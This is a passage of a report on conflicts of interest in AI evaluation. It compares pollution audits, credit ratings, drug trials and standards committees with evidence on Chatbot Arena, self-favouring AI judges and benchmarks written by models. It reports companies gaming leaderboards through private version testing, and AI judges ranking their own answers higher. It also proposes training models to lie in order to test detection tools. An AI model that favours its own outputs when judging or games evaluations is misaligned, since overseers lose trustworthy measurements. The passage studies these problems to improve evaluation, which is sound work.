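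The proposal doesn't include random re-checks or pay for accuracy, which may account for much of the effect in Gujarat. It does mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews important work, but this is a weaker check than a surprise visit from another organisation that repeats the measurement. The fund could add re-checks at modest cost by paying a second evaluator to rerun a random sample of tests on the same version of a model.

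The fund would have to re-check a larger share of work than in Gujarat, because AI evaluators carry out fewer evaluations than pollution auditors take readings. If it re-checked 20% of evaluations at random, an evaluator that carried out ten would have an 89% chance of at least one re-check, but one that carried out two would have only a 36% chance. With so few evaluations, the fund might as well re-check them all, or at least one important result from each.

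Random assignment would also be harder in AI evaluation. In its first year the Gujarat experiment drew on a market of 42 audit firms, and more firms wanted to take part than it needed. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier AI models, and some have ties that would rule them out for particular companies. New evaluators also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where such learning is costly, as in financial auditing. An AI fund could pick one at random from the two or three evaluators qualified for a company and appoint it for two years, which would still stop the company from choosing the most lenient one.

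The fund may also be too small. Tech Policy Press suggests that each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for the largest companies in 2025. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation. A company would need $400 billion of annual capital spending to contribute that much at the suggested rate. The fund could pay for benchmark tests and short assessments at this rate, but it would probably need a much higher one to keep teams of evaluators inside every frontier company.

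### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in September 2026, Accenture's evaluators will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, try to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess whether the models act as intended. Anthropic says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe models during training and question staff directly.

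As Stanciuc reported, the pooled or government funding Anthropic would prefer doesn't exist yet. For now, Anthropic chooses and pays its evaluator, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The comparison shows that the incentives are bad, but not that Accenture will give in to them. Accenture is a large, well-known company that would suffer if it had to admit to a false report, while a small audit firm in Gujarat could sell cheap reports for years with little risk.

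Accenture's other business with Anthropic may matter more than the evaluation fees. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture's shares rose 7% in late trading after the evaluation deal was announced, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), so investors apparently liked the deal.

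Pooled funding wouldn't remove this tie. If a common fund paid Accenture to evaluate Anthropic, Accenture would still earn money by helping businesses use Claude. The Gujarat package had no remedy for an auditor that also sold the plant's products. An AI fund would need a separate rule, perhaps one barring evaluators from assessing any company whose products they sell. Accenture could then evaluate developers it had no such business with, but a consulting firm that works with most of the large developers might have none left to evaluate.

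Anthropic has since added other evaluators, which could serve as a partial check. In October 2026 it said that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access, was also working with SecureBio, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. METR has its own funding, and its August funding update reported about $71 million in commitments raised in six months. If METR and Accenture assessed the same model on the same questions and published their findings separately, readers could see whether Accenture, the paid evaluator, was consistently more favourable. The comparison would be rough because the two organisations also differ in skill and methods, but it would be much better than a report from Accenture alone.

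### Testing a committee that chooses a tool

All these experiments studied people who measure, judge or advise, and none of those people had to choose a shared measuring tool. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges that checked them used the same technology and standard procedures. If the approved meters had all read too low, the auditors and the colleges would have agreed and both been wrong. Re-checks that use the same tool can catch a dishonest operator, but not a builder who designed the tool badly or unfairly.

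Loewenstein and others studied a situation closer to that of a selection committee by asking professionals to judge conflict-of-interest policies. According to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University, physicians were biased when they judged rules for their own field, and financial planners showed a similar but stronger bias. Loewenstein concluded that professionals should help write such rules but shouldn't have sole control over them. AI companies that help write the criteria for a shared tool may have the same bias. But the study measured individual opinions, and a committee's discussion could correct its members' biases or strengthen them.

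A direct test would need tools whose accuracy the experimenters already knew. They could train some AI models to lie in particular situations and leave others alone, then build three lie-detection tools of different quality. Committees would see the documentation and some trial results, as a real panel would, and choose one tool. In most committees, two members would each earn a bonus if their own assigned tool won. The experimenters would assign committees at random to four groups:

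| Group | Members with a stake | Who votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | All five members |
| 2 | Two, who keep it secret | All five members |
| 3 | Two, who disclose it | All five members |
| 4 | Two, who disclose it and submit written evidence | Five other members |

The main result would be how often each group chose the most accurate tool. Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show how much the stakes harm the choice, comparing 2 and 3 would show whether disclosure helps, and comparing 3 and 4 would show what recusal adds. Five people vote in every group, so having fewer voters couldn't explain a worse choice in group 4.

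Before the vote, each member would also bet privately on which tool was the most accurate. If members with a stake bet on a rival's tool but voted for their own, they would be voting strategically. If they bet on their own tool more often than neutral members did, they would probably believe it was the most accurate, as the participants in the company-valuation experiment seemed to believe their estimates. After the vote, members could give up some of their earnings to use a different tool in a later task. The amount that members on the losing side gave up would show how far they accepted the result.

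Such an experiment would be expensive. If recusal raised the share of committees that chose the best tool from 50% to 70%, the experimenters would need about 93 committees in each group, or roughly 2,000 people in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Students would be cheaper than AI engineers but less able to judge the tools. Having each committee make several choices would reduce the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because one committee's choices tend to resemble each other.

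A government institute that often chooses tests could run a smaller experiment as part of its normal work. It could remove the builders' names from the documents for a random half of its selection decisions and see whether reviewers rated well-known companies' tools differently when the names were hidden. This would test only the effect of knowing who built a tool, and experts might recognise some builders anyway. But it would cost little, and the participants would be the people who make these choices in practice.

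## Records from credit rating, medicine and technical standards

Experiments such as the one in Gujarat can show that a stake changes people's judgments, but they are usually small or short. Records from credit rating agencies, drug trials and standards committees cover decades and involve far more money. Their weakness is that nobody assigned the stakes at random. Companies choose which drugs to test and which agencies to pay, so paid and unpaid work may differ for reasons unrelated to the payment.

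The most important of those reasons is quality. A drug company might get good results because its drugs are good, and an AI company might do well on its own benchmark because its models are good. The most useful studies therefore compare what different parties report about the same product.

### The same bonds under two payment systems

A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, on a scale from AAA down to D for default. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

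Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P began charging issuers in 1974, and then the gap disappeared. On average, S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate was worth $51,000 a year in lower interest at 1974 prices. A change in the bonds' quality can't explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating.

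But a company that pays an agency may also tell it more. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, found that after agencies started charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. By this explanation, S&P's ratings would have risen because it had learned good news. But extra information should lower some ratings and raise others, unless companies share mainly good news or the agency had been lowering their ratings for secrecy. Payment may well have made the ratings both better informed and slightly too generous.

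Later defaults also test the quality explanation, because if agencies give long-standing clients better ratings knowing that those clients are safe, fewer of them should default. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships had higher ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default less often. Investors apparently noticed, paying less for these firms' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

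A rating agency's owners, as well as its clients, can influence its ratings. After Moody's went public in 2000, two investors together held about 23.5% of it. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated important companies in which those two investors also held shares more generously than S&P did. The gap was wider where the investors' holdings were larger or had been held for longer, and neither the companies' characteristics nor better information at Moody's explained it. An AI evaluator whose main donor owns shares in a company it tests has a similar tie.

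Charging the users of ratings instead of the bond issuers doesn't guarantee neutrality. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations require some investors to set aside more capital against poorly rated bonds, so these investors benefit when a high-yield bond gets a good rating. A hospital allowed to buy only AI models that pass a safety test could come to prefer a lenient test for the same reason.

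### Ratings after a third competitor grew

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines S&P's and Moody's ratings while a smaller agency, Fitch, was expanding. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because Fitch's share grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn could separate the effect of its growth from trends that affected every industry.

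Where Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. Controlling for each firm's identity and finances reduced this to about one in nine. Ratings also became less informative. In one estimate, firms with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely as firms with good ratings to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

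Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway, and found no sign that it grew faster where borrowing or profits were increasing. The bonds that Fitch rated also tended to have lower ratings from S&P and Moody's, which would hide the effect of Fitch's growth on ratings. Companies could not have caused the rise by shopping for the best rating, because S&P and Moody's rate almost every US corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays.

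These checks didn't settle whether competition affects ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used the same measure of competition, Fitch's market share, and found no relation between it and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. For government debt, the effect seems to depend on the competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did.

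Competition may work better when users soon find out who was right. Becker and Milbourn mention evidence that it improves the work of stock analysts, who make short-term predictions and are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts. Many bonds get their first rating ten or even twenty years before they mature. A programming benchmark is more like a stock analyst's forecast, since customers soon learn whether a model can write working code, while a test for deception is more like a bond rating, since its errors may take much longer to show.

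### Why checks on quality miss the sponsor's influence

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) examined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It was a review for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

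A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that 89% of 409 industry-sponsored trials favoured the sponsor. The share was 92% when companies were the only funders and 80% when others contributed. These figures include no independent trials for comparison. Trials with positive results probably attract more citations, so the shares among all sponsored trials may be lower.

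Poor methods don't explain the difference. Reviewers usually check whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the assignments in advance, followed patients to the end and reported all the outcomes. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on these points. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

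Those checks mostly don't cover what happens before a trial starts or after it ends. According to Medical Xpress (2017), a sponsor may influence, among other things, how researchers frame the question, which results they report and how they describe them. The last kind of influence shows up in the Cochrane data, where conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, said that no standard tool counted industry sponsorship itself as a risk of bias.

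Checklists for AI benchmarks could miss the same things, since clear documentation and a correct answer key don't show whether the builder chose tasks that suit its own models.

### Do sponsors simply have better drugs?

The Cochrane comparison can't answer this question, because sponsored and independent studies often tested different drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) instead compared trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth alone funded 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with a competitor's, Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

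Across 509 published trials, a drug's advantage over the other treatments in its trial was 49% larger when its manufacturer was involved. The objection that better drugs explain this gap was partly right, because companies did choose to test more effective drugs. They also chose weaker drugs for comparison. Both choices exaggerate the gap in simple comparisons of sponsored and independent trials, but neither can explain a gap between trials that compare the same two drugs.

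The gap rose to 83% when Oostrom compared only company-funded trials with each other, and was 39% for pairs of drugs that included at least one trial without a sponsor. This makes sense because rival companies push results in opposite directions, while an independent researcher favours neither drug. Similarly, two AI laboratories that each tested both of their models might disagree with each other more than either disagreed with a neutral evaluator.

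Most of the effect seems to have come from selecting which trials to publish. Oostrom found data on 77 unpublished trials, and good results increased the chance of publication much more for sponsored drugs than for others. Rough estimates suggest that publishing every trial would remove between 50% and 90% of the effect, depending on how many trials are missing. Differences in the dose, the length of the trial or the patients' age and sex explained very little of it.

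In 2005, leading medical journals began to require researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling patients, so others could see if its results never appeared. The sponsorship effect was smaller after that date, and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Other transparency rules and habits were changing at the same time, so registration may not be the only cause.

Oostrom's results come mainly from antidepressant trials, and the antipsychotic trials showed no clear effect on their own. Sponsored trials also tend to take place earlier in a drug's life, when an unusually lucky result may have helped it reach the market. Controlling for the time since approval reduced the effect by less than a fifth.

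The same method would work for AI. Someone could compare two models' scores on several benchmarks of the same skill, some built by each model's developer and some by outsiders. If Lab A's model beat Lab B's only on Lab A's benchmarks, Lab A couldn't explain that result by saying it had the better model.

### Panels that recommend drugs

Panels that write medical guidelines are the closest match to a committee choosing a shared AI tool. Their members judge evidence that others produced, and some have ties to companies that will gain or lose from the decision. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of guidelines and three other kinds of advice, including reports from committees that advise drug regulators. The table shows how many times as likely a favourable recommendation was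 when the people responsible had financial ties to industry.

| What the studies compared | Amount of evidence | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Decisions of advisory committees | 629 reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Votes of individual committee members | 17,816 votes | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.21 |
| Reviews without a systematic search | 457 reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
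| Editorials and other opinion pieces | 284 pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| All four kinds of document combined | 13 studies | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

If 40 out of 100 guideline panels without ties recommended a drug, the best estimate is that about 50 out of 100 panels with ties would, but the data are compatible with anything from 37 to 68. A figure of 37 would mean that ties made panels slightly less favourable. The combined result is more precise, but Nejstgaard and colleagues didn't decide to calculate it until they had seen the data.

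The clearest results, from individual votes, suggest a modest effect. Suppose members without ties approve a product 60% of the time and members with ties 68.4% of the time, a ratio of 1.14. A committee of five that decides by majority would approve 68% of products if nobody had ties, 74% if two members did and 82% if all five did. These figures assume that members vote independently. A member with ties who persuades the others would have more influence than a single vote.

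The quality objection is harder to rule out here than in drug trials. Fifteen of the 21 studies in the review didn't adequately account for other differences between the documents, which often covered different drugs or patients. Experts may have more ties in fields where the drugs work well. A company may also hire experts who already believe in its product.

Hidden ties would have the opposite effect. If researchers count panels with hidden ties as independent, the two groups will look more alike than they are, and the influence of the ties will look smaller. Eleven of the studies relied entirely on disclosures. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts.

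Evidence on whether stricter rules help is limited. The US Food and Drug Administration tightened its limits on committee members' ties in 2008, and a study of meetings from that year onwards found a weaker link between ties and favourable votes than three other studies did. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that the new rules might be the reason. But organisations don't always follow their own rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that, of 41 organisations that required most panel members to be free of conflicts, 25 had issued a guideline that disclosed industry ties for most of its panel.

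Professional interests may also matter. In a study of 12 breast cancer guidelines, panels that included a radiologist were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine screening, which radiologists perform. The confidence interval, 0.92 to 4.77, is too wide to show that the radiologists made a difference. A researcher who has spent ten years on one kind of interpretability tool might similarly favor that kind, and a rule about shares or fees wouldn't cover this interest.

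A company that owns one of the candidate tools has a much larger stake than a doctor who receives speaking fees. The effect on an AI panel could therefore be greater than in medicine, but the medical data can't show by how much.

### Standards committees that took longer to agree

The Internet Engineering Task Force writes many of the standards computers use to communicate over the Internet, and decides by consensus. It produced standards more slowly between 1993 and 2003. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) linked the slowdown to conflicts that arose as the Internet became commercial.

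The same committees also publish documents that don't set standards, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Ordinary delays, such as a paperwork backlog, should affect both kinds of document. Simcoe therefore used the documents that don't set standards to estimate how long agreement would have taken without a conflict. In his early estimates, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time needed for a standard. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months.

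Difficult technology could explain part of this, since a complicated standard may take longer and attract more companies. The comparison documents rule out that explanation only if they became more complicated at the same rate as the standards. The record also measures how quickly the committees agreed, which is little evidence of whether they chose well. They may have spent some of the extra months improving the standard or finding the better proposal, as Farrell and Simcoe's committee model predicts.

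Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested their own model on the written policies of standards bodies. As the model predicts, bodies friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, and owners of better technologies tended to choose the friendlier bodies. This gives some support to the objection from quality, because products with friendlier endorsers may be better. But the bodies also differ in size, industry and purpose, so these correlations don't show what would happen if one body changed its rules.

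### What is likely to carry over to AI tools

Selective publication is the finding most likely to apply to AI, because it requires only that a company can run many tests and choose which results to publish. AI companies can do this far more cheaply than drug companies. A late-stage clinical trial costs $35 million on average, according to figures Oostrom cites, while Iterate.ai ran the models for its benchmark for under $250. A company that compared its model with an equally good rival on five unrelated benchmarks would have a 97% chance of winning at least one.

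A registry could limit selective reporting. Before a trial of candidate tools, each builder would list which tests it planned to run on which models, and the selection panel would count any missing results against the tool. Medical registries work partly because journals can refuse to publish unregistered trials. AI companies publish on their own websites, so a panel would need its own penalty, such as ignoring unregistered results.

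The ratings and the drug trials also show that paid work can be technically good and still favour the payer. Agencies seem to have predicted defaults better once issuers paid them, and sponsored trials were better blinded. A panel shouldn't take a builder's competence as evidence of its neutrality, or assume that a builder with no stake would do the work as well. METR's access to Anthropic's systems suggests that some of the benefits of payment may be available without it.

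An AI panel is also likely to agree slowly because, like the Internet committees, it would be made up of engineers whose employers sell products that depend on the outcome. An AI benchmark could stop being useful before an eight-month argument ended.

The evidence on panels supports recusal less strongly than its popularity in medicine might suggest. The effect is in the expected direction, but it may be too small to justify excluding every expert with a small consulting fee. The case for recusing the owner of a candidate tool is stronger, mainly because the owner has a larger stake.

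The dispute over Fitch makes it unwise to assume that more AI evaluators would produce either better or worse results.

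## Measured bias in AI leaderboards, automated judges and benchmark items

In psychiatric drug trials, most of the sponsor's advantage seems to come from choosing which results to publish. AI companies have been able to publish selectively in a similar way on Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI models. Visitors to its website type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

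### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would reward those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength π and assumes that it beats model *j* with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

The software estimates the strengths that best fit all the votes. If model A beats model B in two-thirds of their contests and B beats model C in two-thirds of theirs, the strengths are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so A should beat C 80% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. Arena then converts the strengths to a points scale, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of contests.

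This works only if the votes are a fair sample of each model's results and the questions stay comparable. Singh and colleagues argue that Arena violated both conditions.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Arena let some companies test several versions of a model under false names and publish a rating only for the one they released. Even if all the versions are equally good, chance will give one the highest rating. If chance errors in the ratings have a standard deviation of σ, that version will be overrated on average by 0.56σ when two versions are tested, 1.54σ when ten are tested and about 2.0σ when 27 are tested.

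Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site in March 2025 by secretly submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had an uncertainty of about plus or minus 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. It implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, which would give a company about 6 extra points for testing two identical copies, 17 points for testing ten copies and 22 points for testing 27.

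The paper's simulation produced larger gains, but two of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. In one passage, testing ten versions adds about 100 points to the expected maximum, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require a σ of about 65, far more than the identical copies suggest. Gains that large are plausible only if the versions differ. In a second live test, two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

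When versions differ, part of the winner's higher rating is deserved, because voters do prefer its answers. The rest comes from luck and shrinks as new votes arrive after release. If a version got 3,000 votes in private and 9,000 after release, and Arena counted them all equally, only a quarter of the part that came from luck would remain. But a company that can test 27 versions still has a better chance of finding one that voters like than a rival that submits its only candidate.

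Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 private model versions from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. They identified the makers by asking the models who had built them, a method that can give wrong answers. Meta was about to launch Llama 4, so its total may be unusually high.

### Unequal shares of the votes

Companies also receive the questions that visitors put to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. One reason is that Arena showed some models much more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka.

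The questions are useful because people repeat them. About 7% of those from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. To measure the possible benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of difficult questions from the site. The copy trained without Arena data beat a standard opponent 23.5% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the copy trained with 30% Arena data and 49.9% for the one with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, so the training apparently improved performance on Arena without making the model better in general. However, an automated judge marked the ArenaHard answers, and the experiment doesn't show that any company trained its models this way.

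Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort ratings when the questions change. Russian questions rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would have an outdated, low rating. Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones, a much smaller difference than the one in exposure.

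### The operators' reply and their new company

Arena's operators replied that they publish the rating of the version a company releases, rather than letting it advertise its highest test score. They also said the simulation treated real differences between models as luck. That is a fair objection to the 100-point figure, but not to the complaint that only some companies knew they could test many versions.

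The operators had already tightened their rules in April 2025, after it emerged that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version tuned to please voters, not the one people could download. They said Meta should have made this clearer. Singh and colleagues wanted them to go further by publishing every private result permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard and stood to gain from more exposure. Other people could repeat the test with identical copies of a model, so Cohere's stake hardly affects the test's value. The counts of private versions are harder to check because Arena leaves private contests out of the data it releases.

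Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. It raised $100 million that May and $150 million more in January 2026, at a valuation of about $1.7 billion. It now sells evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks can also be its customers. Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led the first funding round, also owns shares in the AI company Mistral. Moody's has a similar tie to its two largest shareholders. None of this shows that money has changed a rating, but the company has more to lose by offending a large developer than the research project had.

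### Separating favouritism from quality in automated judges

Many benchmarks use automated judges instead of human voters. If a Qwen model prefers answers from other Qwen models, it may be biased, or those answers may be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated these explanations by having different judges compare the same answers. They used four families of open models from 2024 and had a judge from each family compare answers from all four. Within its own family, each judge marked only answers from other models.

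The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, counting a tie as half a win. The last column compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, which is a common mistake.

| Family | Wins with its own family's judge | Wins with the other three judges | Favouritism (points) | Misleading measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54% | 51% | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen | 62% | 54% | 8 | 16 |
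| Gemma | 54% | 46% | 8 | 6 |
| Yi | 50% | 42% | 8 | 0 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own model family about 8 extra points. The misleading measure makes the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge look fair because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

The other three judges could still be wrong about quality, so Awuni and colleagues also asked people to compare some of the answers. Taking the human verdicts into account didn't reduce the favouritism. But two people agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs, so this check could have missed small differences in quality.

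AI judges may favour answers from their own model family because the writing is familiar. Those answers were easier for each judge to predict word by word, and the favouritism shrank by 61% when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this. They don't treat that as proof that familiarity causes the favouritism, because predictable answers may also be better ones.

Answer order affected the judges' verdicts more than model family did. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges changed their verdict on 55% of pairs. The researchers counted those pairs as ties, which prevents the order from favouring either family but may also hide some real favouritism.

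### How much newer judges favour themselves

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used the same approach with eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and then each ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The measure of bias is

$$D=\bar r_{\text{others}}-r_{\text{own}}$$

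where *r̄* is the average rank that the other seven judges gave an answer and *r* is the rank from the model that wrote it. All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. Its own answers came out at about 1.7 on average in its own rankings and about 4.7 in everyone else's.

Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97, but it could not have been much higher. The other judges ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, so even if it had ranked itself first every time, its bias would have been only about 1.0. The figures therefore don't reliably show which judge is the fairest.

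When the judges gave scores out of 5 instead of ranks, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored its own 0.09 points lower. These low scores aren't good evidence of fairness, because a strict judge gives everyone low scores, and both models still ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. The smallest Qwen model showed no clear bias when it ranked the answers without a list of criteria, though this test covered only 100 questions.

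The automated judges here were biased even with the models' names hidden, and revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%. Hiding names should help when people do the judging, but a panel that wants neutral automated judging has to choose the judges carefully as well as remove the names.

A simple precaution is to ignore each model's ranking of its own answers. Doing this to Ansari and colleagues' overall results would move GPT-5.6 Sol from fourth place to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, and change nothing else. With eight judges, one biased vote has limited influence. A competing company's model could distort the results much more if it were the only judge. OpenAI's models are the most commonly used judges in medical AI benchmarks, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite.

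In *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026), eleven open models judged whether answers to questions about pictures were correct. All favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average and 12.9 for the smallest model. A majority vote of the eleven agreed with people in 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. Known correct answers may help keep the average bias small. Ansari and colleagues' study has only the other seven models as a standard of quality, because its doctors hadn't finished checking the medical answers.

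Some apparent favouritism is fair. Awuni and colleagues cite 2025 research by Wei-Lin Chen and others, which found that on tasks with checkable answers, models preferred their own work in some cases because it was better.

### Questions written by a model's own family

A builder can also favour a model through the choice of questions. Three studies from 2026 compared how models scored on questions written by models from their own family and on other questions.

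The largest exceptions appear in *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), which tested 24 models on 750 tasks that involved online tools. Models from several families wrote the tasks. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own family. But GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest, and GPT-5.4-mini had a gap of 28 points. Without its family's tasks, GLM-5.1 would fall from second place to third, though the overall ranking would barely change.

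One possible cause is that the benchmark replays tool results recorded during the original solver's run. A model that takes a step that solver never took gets an error instead of a result. If GLM models tend to solve problems in similar ways, they would get fewer of these errors when the recording came from a GLM solver.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *SemVerBench*, asked six models whether particular versions of software met stated requirements. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each wrote 60 of the 240 questions, and independent software supplied the correct answers. No model did significantly better on its own family's questions, although GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on them and Gemini scored 14 points lower. With so few questions, the study would usually miss an advantage smaller than about 13 points, so it is weak evidence of no advantage.

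*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with nearly 15,000 usable questions on computing, mathematics, medicine and understanding other people's thoughts. Zheng and colleagues found that family effects were usually modest overall and sometimes negative. However, a Gemini model marked the roughly 22% of answers that had no mechanical check, which could have added its own favouritism. By contrast, Kamiński and colleagues cite Yuan and others, who found that models scored too highly on benchmarks they had generated.

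All these comparisons have a weakness similar to that of the misleading measure of judges. A model family may score well on its own questions because they suit it or because they are easy for every model. GLM-5.1's gap would be much more worrying if other models scored no higher on GLM's tasks than on the rest. Gemini's questions may likewise have been hard for every model.

Even a reliable finding of zero average bias would be little evidence about a benchmark that a company builds for itself. In these studies, models wrote questions on researchers' instructions and had nothing to gain. A company's staff know what their product does well, decide which subjects to include, and can drop questions after seeing the results. Suppose two equally good models each answer 140 of 200 questions correctly. If the builder of the first model drops ten questions that only the second answered correctly,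 its model leads by 73.7% to 68.4%, even if every remaining question is fair and the answer key has no errors.

### Who builds the benchmarks that matter

In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) estimated how much influence each organisation has over AI benchmarks. They weighted benchmarks from a public registry by academic citations and, to a lesser extent, approval from programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, then divided each benchmark's weight equally among the institutions whose researchers had built it. The top three institutions held about 49% of the total weight, and the largest held 31%. By comparison, the most productive maker of AI models had produced about 17% of the models in their data.

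The 49% figure is uncertain because it conflicts with the concentration index that Cebrian and colleagues report. The index, the sum of every institution's squared share, is 0.042, but a 31% share would contribute 0.096 by itself. If the index is right, the top three institutions together can't hold more than about 35%. The researchers also used an AI model to infer many authors' affiliations, and it may have made mistakes.

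On a different measure, which counts links to benchmarks and their authors, Google, Microsoft and Stanford University come first. Google and Microsoft both sell AI models. A hidden bias in a popular benchmark affects many more comparisons than one in a test that few people use, though an organization's influence isn't evidence that its benchmarks are biased.

Cebrian and colleagues also simulated how benchmarks become popular. A small but steady supply of new benchmarks reduced concentration sharply, while making people more reluctant to reuse old ones had little effect. If the real market works similarly, funding new benchmarks would reduce one builder's influence more than warning people about overused benchmarks would.

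### Companies that sell training data and rank the results

Some evaluators have a less obvious stake because they sell training data to the companies they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) uses Scale AI as its main example. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards rely on secret questions and expert judges, and the company's website listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it was evaluating their models. Maini himself worked for DatologyAI, which prepares training data.

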